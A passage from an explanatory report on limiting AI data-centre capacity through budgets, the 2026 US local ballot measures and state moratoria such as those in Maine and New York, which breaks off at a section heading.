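# Public votes on compute and electricity budgets for AI: how they work and what they limit

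## What an AI infrastructure budget is, and who sets it now

An AI infrastructure budget is a publicly set total of electric power, computing capacity or spending that all AI facilities in a jurisdiction share over a period. For example, a state might allow AI data centres a combined 2,000 megawatts until 2030 and let companies compete for shares of it. Fishing quotas and emissions caps work the same way, with a public body setting the total from which individual shares are taken.

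Several kinds of limits on data centres reached US ballots and state legislatures in 2026. In most places, though, no public body sets the total amount of AI infrastructure. That amount results from corporate spending plans, shortages of chips and grid connections, and many separate permits.

### From money to running AI

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. In an AI data centre, many of the computers contain specialised chips called accelerators. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly supplied by Nvidia, though Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own accelerators. The chips are used for training, which produces a model by running enormous datasets through it, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests.

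Compute is the capacity for both jobs. It can be measured by the number of chips installed or by the operations they perform. The unit for operations is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A leading AI chip performs about a thousand trillion of them per second. A person doing one every second would need about 32 million years to do as many.

Most of the money goes into chips and the machines around them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, telling investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its technical investment that quarter went into servers and networking equipment and the other 35% into data centres. The servers and networking equipment have useful lives of about six years, while the data centres last between seven and 40 years. A building and its grid connection can therefore outlast several generations of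 chips, and a limit on power doesn't stop the owner from installing better ones (a later section works out the effect on training compute).

Electricity comes last in the sequence and is often the slowest part. By 2027, a single advanced server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. To supply a hall of these racks, a developer asks the local utility for a connection and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. Some developers avoid the queue by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that this route is reliably faster, because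 gas turbines are also scarce.

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, about that of 500 electric kettles boiling at once. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity used in an hour at a rate of one megawatt, roughly what an average American home uses in five weeks. National statistics use the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a million MWh.

A site with a 100 MW connection would use 876,000 MWh a year if it ran constantly at full power. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, puts average use at around half of the connection, because operators hold capacity back for redundancy and maintenance, but notes that this figure is poorly documented. On that estimate, the site draws about 50 MW on average and uses about 438,000 MWh a year. Anyone who writes a budget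 has to specify which of these numbers it limits.

### The present scale

According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity use that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. In spring, the agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. By November 2026, its figure was roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

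The American share is much larger. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. If data centres use half their grid capacity on average, the central forecast implies 148 GW of grid connections, with about 17 GW added every year. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

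These forecasts deserve some caution. In early 2025 the IEA expected US data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the Berkeley figure of 649 TWh, although the two methods are broadly alike. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how many chips will ship. Smith and colleagues also leave out any future shortage of grid power and any new regulation, so their figure is best read as the electricity the expected chips would use if all of them could get power.

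National percentages also don't show how concentrated the demand is. A typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction will use 20 times as much, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. A county that hosts one of the largest in effect takes on the electricity demand of a large city.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up what five companies told investors they would spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, which came to as much as $828 billion. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For instance, Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the $78.7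 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter to its cloud business. The spending is also worldwide, so no single jurisdiction could cap all of it.

Company boards set these spending plans, which are the nearest thing to an AI infrastructure budget that exists today, and revise them from quarter to quarter. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The companies have much less freedom over the longer term. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed that amount to data centres, leases and energy. A public budget adopted in 2027 would come after companies had signed many of the contracts it was meant to govern.

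### One project and the consents it needs

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW AI data centre on farmland in an American county and lease it to a large cloud company. The developer needs five things from other people and usually pursues several at once.

The first is land. If the zoning does not allow a data centre, the county board or city council has to rezone the site or grant a special permit, normally after a public hearing. A public vote is easiest to bring about at this stage. In many places residents can petition for a referendum on whether to keep or reject what officials have decided, or for an initiative, a measure that citizens draft themselves. Officials may know little about a project when they decide. Mitchell and Farrell (2026), in *The AI Data Center Race and Big Tech Monopoly Power*, complain that developers rely on non-disclosure agreements to secure permits and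 subsidies. Both write for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group opposed to the power of large technology companies, and they want states to ban these agreements, require a full impact review and give localities an explicit legal power to refuse.

A data center also needs environmental permits. State or regional agencies regulate the exhaust from backup generators, and state rules govern how much water the site may take and discharge. Agency staff apply standards already set by legislation, and an applicant who meets them can normally expect a permit. Voters can change the standards but have little say over a single application.

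The grid connection involves more parties. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry another 200 MW. The state's utility commission approves the terms on which large customers connect, including how costs are divided between the data centre and other customers. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in a minority of states. Voters also elect the boards of some publicly owned utilities. Federal regulators oversee transmission between states. A budget in megawatts would fit most naturally at this stage, since a state law or initiative could bar the commission from approving AI connections beyond a given total, and the utility already meters every customer. A site with its own gas plant would escape such a rule unless the rule also covered on-site generation.

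Tax terms determine whether the project is financially attractive, but rarely whether it is lawful. State legislatures exempt servers from sales tax, and counties reduce property tax for several years. Owners replace servers about every six years, so an equipment exemption can save them money each time. Voters in some states could repeal such an exemption by initiative, but several state constitutions keep certain tax and spending questions off the ballot. Mitchell and Farrell would subsidise only projects with broad local benefits, which they think most data centres lack.

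Voters have the least say over finance, because the developer's board, its tenant and its lenders decide the sum and no public body approves it. Lenders matter more than they used to because, as the IEA notes, data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for from their own balance sheets. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more cash on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Nervous bond buyers could therefore shrink the build-out without a vote. A public limit on spending would need new law, probably national. Mitchell and Farrell's closest proposal is that Congress and financial regulators should restrict how much of the build-out is financed with debt.

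Officials can stop the project at several of these stages, but none of them is normally responsible for asking how much AI capacity the state or country should have. Utilities and grid operators do add up expected demand, but their purpose is to meet it.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that most writers on AI governance assume either a market, in which owners decide what happens to compute, or a state, in which a regulator imposes rules from above. He adds the commons, in which the people who use or depend on a resource govern it together, as some farmers do with irrigation water. Grid capacity fits this model well because a megawatt that one user takes is unavailable to others. A budget set by voters would combine the commons with the state, since the people affected would choose the rule and the state would enforce it against companies that never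 agreed to it.

### Site veto, size threshold and budget

A site veto is the power to approve or refuse one project or one piece of land, usually through a zoning decision like the one above. It can completely protect a particular valley or neighbourhood, but it doesn't limit total capacity. If a county board refuses half of all applications, capacity will still double if applications double.

A size threshold limits how large each facility can be, but not how many can be built. If a state forbids AI data centres larger than 25 MW, a developer can still build 40 sites of 24 MW each, for a total of 960 MW, and then build more.

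Under an infrastructure budget of 500 MW, the same developer can build 20 of those sites, using 480 MW in total. The twenty-first needs 24 MW and only 20 MW remain, so the developer has to delay it, shrink it or build it elsewhere. A single 450 MW campus fits within the budget but would be illegal under the threshold. A legislature that wants to limit both the size of each site and the total can adopt both rules.

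A moratorium, a temporary halt to permits or construction, behaves like a budget of zero for new capacity with an end date attached.

Efficiency standards have the same gap as size thresholds. In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish relative reductions, meaning less energy per query or computation, from absolute reductions in total energy use. They found many relative reductions but no credible cap on total demand in the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre operator Equinix. They openly argue against expansion, but the IEA's figures show a similar pattern. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. People used AI more, and for heavier tasks such as generating video.

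### Two aims

People who want limits on AI infrastructure generally have one of two aims. Some want to protect the areas around data centres from higher household electricity bills, damage to wells and rivers, noise and the loss of farmland. Others want to slow AI development itself, because they think AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone can make them safe or adapt laws and jobs to them. Training and running models takes compute, which requires chips, buildings and power that a government can find and count.

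A resident worried about bills and wells might have no objection to a 300 MW site that recycles its cooling water, pays for its own power lines and stands miles from the nearest house. For someone who wants to slow AI, that site is as bad as any other 300 MW site with the same chips. A strict national ceiling on compute might satisfy this second person, but if most of the permitted compute ended up on one vast campus, the ceiling would not protect the town beside it.

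A town that refuses a project gets what it wanted even if the project moves to the next state, but the refusal then does little to slow AI beyond causing some delay. The town also has little reason to care whether the servers run AI or stream films, since both draw power and need cooling, while a limit meant to slow AI has to distinguish between these uses.

Mitchell and Farrell's programme falls mostly on the local side. They want firm standards on water, air pollution and noise, and they want data centres to pay the full cost of their utility service and communities to have the power to refuse them. They set no ceiling on total capacity. They also want governments to support a network of smaller data centres and to make large ones reserve some compute for local use, which fits a size threshold better than a budget. Yet they insist that the opposition is about more than nuisance, and trace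 it to anger that a few companies are steering the economy and society. A campaign, or even a single voter, can have both aims, but whoever drafts the measure has to decide whether it will cover gallons and peak megawatts in one county or chips across a country.

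## Putting the question to voters: the ballot measures of 2026

In 2026, local voters in the United States decided 49 ballot measures on data centres by early December, and favoured limits in 46. Some places banned data centres, others banned only large ones, and a few gave residents a vote on future projects. The measures that stopped short of an outright ban mostly dealt with a site, a size of facility or a procedure, and didn't limit total compute or electricity use. An outright ban in effect sets that limit at zero.

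### What each kind of vote binds

More than half of November's measures began as initiatives, which residents draft themselves, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). The number of signatures required usually depends on turnout at an earlier election. In Janesville, Wisconsin, campaigners needed 3,915, about 15% of the votes cast there in the last race for governor. The clerk certified 3,927, according to *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026) on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections.

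An initiative that passes binds the city like any other local law. Some sponsors seek instead to amend the city charter, which sets out what the city government may do. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that residents of Harwood, North Dakota, chose a charter amendment because they thought it was stronger than an ordinance.

In a referendum, voters decide whether to uphold a decision that officials have already made, so people who oppose an approved project vote no. Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 signatures to challenge the decision and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four rezonings. The vote settles the use of those parcels for now, but it doesn't stop the council from rezoning other land.

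A council can also refer a question to voters without a petition. The council of Monterey Park, California, put a data-centre ban on the ballot, and voters passed it. Boulder City, Nevada, asked voters whether to allow data centres on a particular tract of desert, and they voted no. Both results are binding, but officials choose the wording and date of a referred question.

Advisory votes are not binding, so a council can still approve a project that voters oppose. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, told their council not to approve AI data centres, and 83.27% opposed them in Chouteau Township, near St. Louis, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). In Bloomington, Illinois, 77.5% wanted a moratorium on the largest data centres. The council had already adopted a six-month pause in May, and the city has since drafted rules for developers.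 An advisory vote can still frighten elected officials, particularly early in a project. The Wisconsin village of Wrightstown had only held preliminary talks with a developer when 87% of its voters opposed data centres in August.

A standing voter-approval requirement usually starts as an initiative. Once it passes, each later project above a stated size must win its own election, so residents can veto each one.

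### The results of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on the day of the midterm elections. The side favouring limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. They also rejected the remaining measure, in Harwood, which would have added checks on large projects.

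| Result | Type of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Approved | Partial ban | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Approved | Voter-approval requirement | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Approved | Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Illinois |
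| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Defeated | Advisory question supporting data centres | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Defeated | Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Defeated | Permission for data centres on a tract of land | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Defeated | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
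| Defeated | Extra review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 results in favour of limits were advisory. Of the 31 with legal force, 17 were full or partial bans and three were temporary halts. In six, voters rejected a particular site or an agreement with a particular company. The other five changed the conditions for building, through zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees. Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted every planned facility. In Perry, for example, a developer can still build and seek the tax incentives, provided it gives the community financial guarantees.

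Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Illinois held seven, Maine four and Kansas three, and six other states held one each. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury passed partial bans, which apply to data centres that draw more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Trenton, campaigners for a ban with the same threshold needed an order from the state's Supreme Court to get it on the ballot, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

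The published tallies differ slightly. Rogelberg uses the polling firm Redbud Consulting's count of 45 measures, while Mahoney writes of nearly 40. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Bonatesta lists three, possibly because Bonatesta counts some bans with only narrow exceptions as partial. All agree that Harwood was the only place to go the other way.

The side favouring limits won all 40 contests, 27 in which a yes vote meant limits and 13 in which a no vote did. Voters' tendency to say no to unfamiliar questions is therefore unlikely to explain the lopsided result. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts measures by the effect of a yes vote to distinguish a choice to restrict data centres from a habit of voting no.

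### Why Harwood voted the other way

Harwood is a town of about 940 people near Fargo. In September 2025 its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre by Applied Digital, a Texas company. Rogelberg reports that the mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company in July. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the ballot measure, told her that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began.

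The amendment that Swartz's group drafted was less restrictive than Ohio's bans. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that it would have required an independent technical review, more public information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence for large projects. The amendment lost by 325 votes to 105. It would not have affected the Applied Digital campus, and the mayor, who opposed it, objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centres. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the sponsors blamed the defeat largely on a campaign against the measure.

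The campus was already under construction, which may have mattered because residents could no longer stop the project they were angry about. But that can't be the whole explanation, since two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed new controls even though their measure could not affect the huge data centre already being built there. With 430 ballots in one small town, local personalities and the quality of the two campaigns could easily have decided the result.

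### Four designs

#### Monterey Park: a ban that only voters can lift

Measure NDC banned data centres throughout Monterey Park by amending the city's general plan, which governs land use. It passed in June with 88.34% of the vote (10,321 to 1,362), according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban lasts until voters reverse it.

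The measure followed a fight over a proposed data centre of about 218,400 square feet with a peak demand of 50 MW. According to the project documents, the city would receive around $5 million a year in tax revenue. Opponents thought the demands on power and water outweighed the revenue, and the developer eventually withdrew.

By sending the measure to the ballot, the council gave up a power it already had. A council can normally change its own zoning after an election or a good offer from a developer. Here, a future council that wants the tax revenue will have to persuade the public first. The measure would also delay a project that most residents liked, such as a small data centre for a hospital, until the city could hold a vote.

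The ban covers all data centres in the city, whatever their size and whether or not they are used for AI. The neighbouring suburb of Alhambra adopted its own ban in November. Neither ban limits what Los Angeles or the rest of California may build.

#### Port Washington: a trigger in the tax rules

Port Washington's measure, which passed on 7 April, deals with public money. Wisconsin cities can create a tax incremental district, an area where the extra property tax from rising land values helps pay for the development. The city had approved $458 million of this financing for a $15 billion data centre that Vantage is building for OpenAI's Stargate programme.

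Port Washington's new ordinance requires a majority vote at a general or special election before the city can create a tax incremental district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs of more than $10 million. The ballot question, printed in full in WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026), also covers any district that requires "a large capital expenditure" but does not define "large." The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, but the Vantage project keeps its $458 million.

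The rule applies to more than data centres. Its $10 million threshold is far below the cost of an AI campus, and a housing scheme or a factory could easily cross it. Business groups opposed the measure on these grounds and failed to have a court block the vote. A data-centre developer that could afford to build without the tax district would not need a vote. The ordinance therefore limits what the city contributes to a project, and limits construction only where the project depends on that contribution.

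*Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) quotes the founder of the sponsoring group saying that other communities could treat the vote as a precedent. Dozens of places held votes later in the year, but far more of them adopted bans than tax rules.

#### Grove City: three physical triggers

Under Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, a development needs voter approval if it uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a development's impact on the community.

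Campaigners concerned about water estimated on a local podcast, The Grove Guys, that the hospital in Grove City uses about 40,000 gallons a day, and that data centres of the size proposed locally typically use between 500,000 and a million. Cooling systems vary a great deal, and a data centre that recirculates its cooling water might stay far below the water trigger. At 100 MW, it would still need a vote because of its electricity use.

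The three triggers make the rule harder to avoid than a single threshold would, but a developer could still split a project into 19 MW facilities on 40 acres each, unless the city treated them as one development. The rule also applies to large warehouses and factories unrelated to computing.

#### Janesville: a price limit on one site

Janesville's initiative applies to one piece of city-owned land, the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008. The city must now win a referendum before it can lease, sell or transfer the undeveloped land, or approve building there, for a project costing more than $450 million. If voters turn a plan down, any new plan for the site needs a new referendum. The measure passed with 62.82% of the vote, according to unofficial results in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026).

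The initiative was a response to a proposed 800 MW campus of 11 buildings, priced at $8 billion. At that price of $10 million per megawatt, a data centre of about 45 MW would reach the trigger. If the tenant's servers also counted towards the cost, a much smaller data centre would reach it. The campus proposal had already failed by the time Schulz reported the result, so the rule will apply to later proposals.

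Business groups argued that the vote would make a difficult site harder to redevelop, since it needs about $30 million of cleanup before anyone builds. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce added that such uncertainty sends investment elsewhere (a later section examines that claim). Supporters thought the delay was worthwhile. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer for the measure, told Schulz that it made local government more accountable on one of the city's most important sites. The rule does not apply to privately owned farmland a few miles away.

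### Whether any measure set a total

None of the categories in Bonatesta's breakdown is an infrastructure budget. The bans set a total of zero within one city, and the 25 MW rules limit each facility. The approval requirements set no total, because voters may approve any number of projects.

A proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution would have prohibited building data centres with an "aggregate power demand" above 25 MW anywhere in the state. Its supporters had until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures. The amendment did not reach the November ballot, and Ohioans decided 21 questions, all of them local.

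The idea survived in some local measures. Sunbury's charter amendment, which its council certified for the ballot two weeks after the state deadline, is titled "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center" (1808Delaware, 2026). The proposed state amendment had the same title. Because the title refers to "a data center", the word "aggregate" in the state proposal more naturally means the combined demand of everything within one facility than a total shared by several. That would make it a size threshold.

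Measure 1 in Mandan, North Dakota, on which residents vote on 15 December, may come closer to an electricity budget. It would prohibit "both large-scale and multiple data centers" with a combined demand of 25 MW or more in the city and its territories (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). If "multiple" means every data centre in Mandan, the city would have a budget of just under 25 MW, so it could allow two 12 MW sites but not a third. If it means several buildings in one project, the measure would limit the size of each project, and developers could not avoid the limit by splitting a project into smaller pieces.

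*Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (Thompson, 2026) reports that residents petitioned for the limit in September. McCauley traces the measure to a data centre planned by Stark Power. Construction has not begun, and the project still needs the city's approval. Even on the broader reading, McCauley's summary mentions no method for dividing the 25 MW among applicants, so the first developer to win approval could take nearly all of it.

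On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Residents had forced both votes with petitions of 425 signatures each. One ordinance allows $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other allows $5 billion for acquiring land. The city leases the project to the developer's companies and accepts agreed payments in place of taxes.

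The two approvals were the year's second and third results in favour of data centres. Clarksville's voters did set a ceiling in dollars, but only for one project and at more than eight times its stated cost of $6.6 billion. They were voting on the financing, and McCauley notes that the question was not a direct vote on whether to build the data centre. One more vote is due on 8 December, in Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium on new or expanded data centres with at least 2,500 square feet of data-centre area.

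### How far the results reach

The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. A measure usually needs a nearby project that alarms people, a group willing to collect signatures, and state or local rules that allow the vote. Half of November's contests were in Ohio, while Virginia, the state with the most data centres, had none. Other petitions failed before reaching a ballot, so the tally also leaves out some places where campaigners were weaker or the law made it harder to get a vote.

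Polls suggest that opposition is nonetheless common elsewhere. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) reports that 72% of voters told Quinnipiac in September that they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Mahoney puts the share of voters who rejected data centres on 3 November at 77%. The September poll and the November vote are close enough that self-selection probably doesn't explain most of the result, although it is easier to oppose a hypothetical project in a poll than to vote down a real one that would bring tax revenue.

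Turnout and the size of the electorate also varied. In Port Washington, 50.88% of registered voters voted, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*. Monterey Park, with 11,683 votes, and Harwood, with 430, each count as one contest in the national tally. The record of 46 out of 49 shows how consistently one side won, but is a poor guide to how many Americans have voted for limits.

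Voters gave mostly local reasons. Thornton lists air and noise pollution, higher utility bills, and anger at tax incentives and secret agreements between officials and developers. Trapnell adds water and land use. In northern Florida, an organiser for Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that people at the door brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. These accounts come from reporters and campaigners, who tend to speak to the most committed residents.

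Many people also objected to how officials had made the decisions. Stephanie Justice, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that voters were tired of learning about projects long after the fact. Residents with this complaint might accept a data centre of any size if they got early notice and a real hearing. A cap on total megawatts set by a distant state agency could even make their complaint worse.

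Some accounts also mention worry about AI itself. WUWM includes the use of AI in jobs and the arts among the concerns about data centres in Wisconsin, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the economic impact of AI alongside energy bills and land use. It is hard to tell how much this worry contributed to the votes. A national poll that Miller cites found that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but it treated the two as a single issue, so a voter worried about losing a job to AI could have given the same answer as one worried about a dry well.

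The other polls have a similar problem. In a national Marquette Law School survey published in February, 62% said the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits, but the result doesn't show whose costs they had in mind. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. This shows statewide support for limits, but a temporary ban could appeal equally to people who want to slow AI and to people who want better water rules before construction resumes. A pollster could separate the two motives by asking separately about two identical buildings, one for training AI models and one for streaming films.

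## Budgets set by legislatures, governors and proposed national bodies

State and national politicians proposed much broader limits in 2026 than any town could adopt, but few took effect. By June, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to halt data-centre construction, and two of those bills had passed, in Maine and New York. Maine's governor vetoed her state's bill. New York's governor left her state's bill unsigned and ordered a narrower halt on her own authority. A bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide until Congress passes a long list of safeguards. None of these measures sets a cap on construction after the halt ends.

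### What a wider jurisdiction can do

In spring 2026, developers had plans for data centres in five New York communities: Lysander (300 MW), Tonawanda (300 MW), Massena (635 MW), Ilion (200 MW) and Albany (180 MW). These figures, which total 1,615 MW, come from the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre at the State University of New York. Each community can resist its own project, and Lysander's board imposed a six-month halt in May. But all five projects would draw on the same state grid, and no community has a say over the other four projects. The state can consider them together and decide how much demand the grid should carry.

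States also have powers that towns lack. A state utility commission can put data centres in a separate rate class, with electricity prices that apply only to them. State agencies can withhold environmental permits across the whole state. They can also pay for engineers and inspectors, while a small town may have to rely on the developer's figures.

Congress can go further by restricting exports of AI chips and by making the end of a halt depend on national laws about AI itself, such as one requiring a safety review of every new model.

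### Maine and the mill in Jay

Maine nearly became the first state to halt new large data centres. On 14 April its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred new data centres with loads of at least 20 MW until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also have created a 14-person council to advise the state on how to protect electricity customers, keep the grid reliable and limit environmental damage while still allowing suitable projects.

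Representative Melanie Sachs, the sponsor of LD 307, wanted time to write rules before the industry arrived. She said states that had allowed rapid development were now trying to add rules retroactively. Maine could attract developers because its electricity is often cheaper than elsewhere in New England, its climate is cool and its local permitting is not always strong. Bangor's council had adopted its own six-month halt the day before the bill passed, and one member complained that the state had no policy framework to help the city write local rules.

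Business groups urged Governor Janet Mills to veto the bill. The state Chamber of Commerce pointed to Jay, a community of fewer than 5,000 people where a developer was proposing a data centre. Jay had lost jobs and tax revenue when its paper mill closed. Mills had told reporters that the bill needed an exemption for this project, but the legislature passed it without one. She vetoed it on 24 April. According to the Rockefeller Institute, she said she supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted the Jay site.

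A single project therefore stopped a statewide rule, which points to a weakness of setting the total at zero. Legislators can admit a project only by writing an exemption, and other towns with closed mills can then ask for the same. A budget above zero could have reserved some megawatts for Jay and left other developers to compete for the rest, but legislators would have had to choose a number before the council had advised them on what Maine could support. The halt had a fixed end date, so it would have lapsed even if the council's work had produced no new law.

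The veto left the matter to local governments and to the voters who passed Maine's four local limits in November.

Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed H.727, a bill on large AI data centres, on 28 May. The House voted 83 to 52 to override the veto, seven votes short of two-thirds. James (2026), a Democratic legislator who wanted the bill to pass, writes in *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* that Republicans had supported it before the veto and then switched. Governors can't normally veto a measure that voters pass by initiative, which gives campaigners a reason to prefer that route where state law allows it.

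The 14 state bills in the Rockefeller Institute's comparison differ widely in the size of data centre they cover. Virginia's applies to data centres of 1 MW or more, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin start at 100 MW. Four other bills specify no size.

Nine of the 14 halts would end on a set date or after a set number of years. Minnesota's would last until the utility commission submitted a report, and at least until July 2027. South Carolina's would last until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework." Such conditions give officials a reason to finish the work, but they also let opponents of data centres prolong the halt by delaying the report or the law. Virginia's bill would end the halt once utilities had fulfilled all interconnection requests, or in July 2028. That might clear a backlog, but it would not limit data centres after the halt ended.

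### New York's Act and New York's order

On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which is separate from the legislature's moratorium and narrower, although some reports say she signed the legislature's version. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reported that day that the legislature had passed a bill with a one-year halt, but the governor decided to act on her own. ABC News' *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul to sign moratorium on data centers* (2026) also describes the measure as an order, and as the first statewide moratorium in the country.

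The legislature's bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, passed both houses on 4 June and would stop new permits for large data centres for one year. Most of its other provisions would remain in force after the halt, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Each later permit would need a public hearing in the host community. Data centres above 20 MW would have their own electricity and water rates and would have to invest in the local community. Those above 5 MW would face efficiency goals and labour standards.

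The two measures also allow different projects. The comparison below draws on a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

| | Responsible Data Center Development Act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the halt applies | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What it halts | New permits for large data centres | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency |
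| Projects it lets through | Those already under construction when the law takes effect | Those with a complete state application before the order |
| When the halt ends | After one year | When the state finishes an environmental review |
| Status | Passed 4 June, not signed as of 2 September | In force since 14 July |

The order holds up a project if the developer has poured the foundations but not completed its application for a state permit, while the Act would let that project continue. If a developer has completed its application but has not started building, the order lets the agency process the permit, but the Act would make the developer wait.

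Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. They also exempt Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for academic research. A university could therefore expand its AI computing while a private company waited. New York has not set a total budget to divide among users, but these exemptions already give some uses priority over others.

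#### The review

The order requires the state's Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, to prepare a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of a whole class of projects. The statement must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also take public comments and hold a hearing. The halt ends when the department submits the final statement and its findings.

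Hochul expected this to take about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner points out that the order has no fixed deadline, so the length of the halt depends on how quickly the department works. A governor can also revoke an executive order without asking the legislature, which gives developers and opponents less certainty than a statute would.

The review could supply much of the evidence for setting a budget, such as how much new demand the grid can take before bills rise. But DLA Piper's list of its subjects doesn't include how much data-centre capacity the state should allow. The order's other instructions concern the terms on which data centres expand. One agency must advise towns on bargaining with developers, and the utility department must consider making data centres pay in advance for grid upgrades.

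The Act's report would be closer to an inventory, counting existing data centres and active proposals and recording the current and maximum capacity of existing sites in gigawatts. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the report is due no sooner than 18 months after the Act becomes law, so the one-year halt would end at least six months before legislators had the figures.

#### What the order reaches

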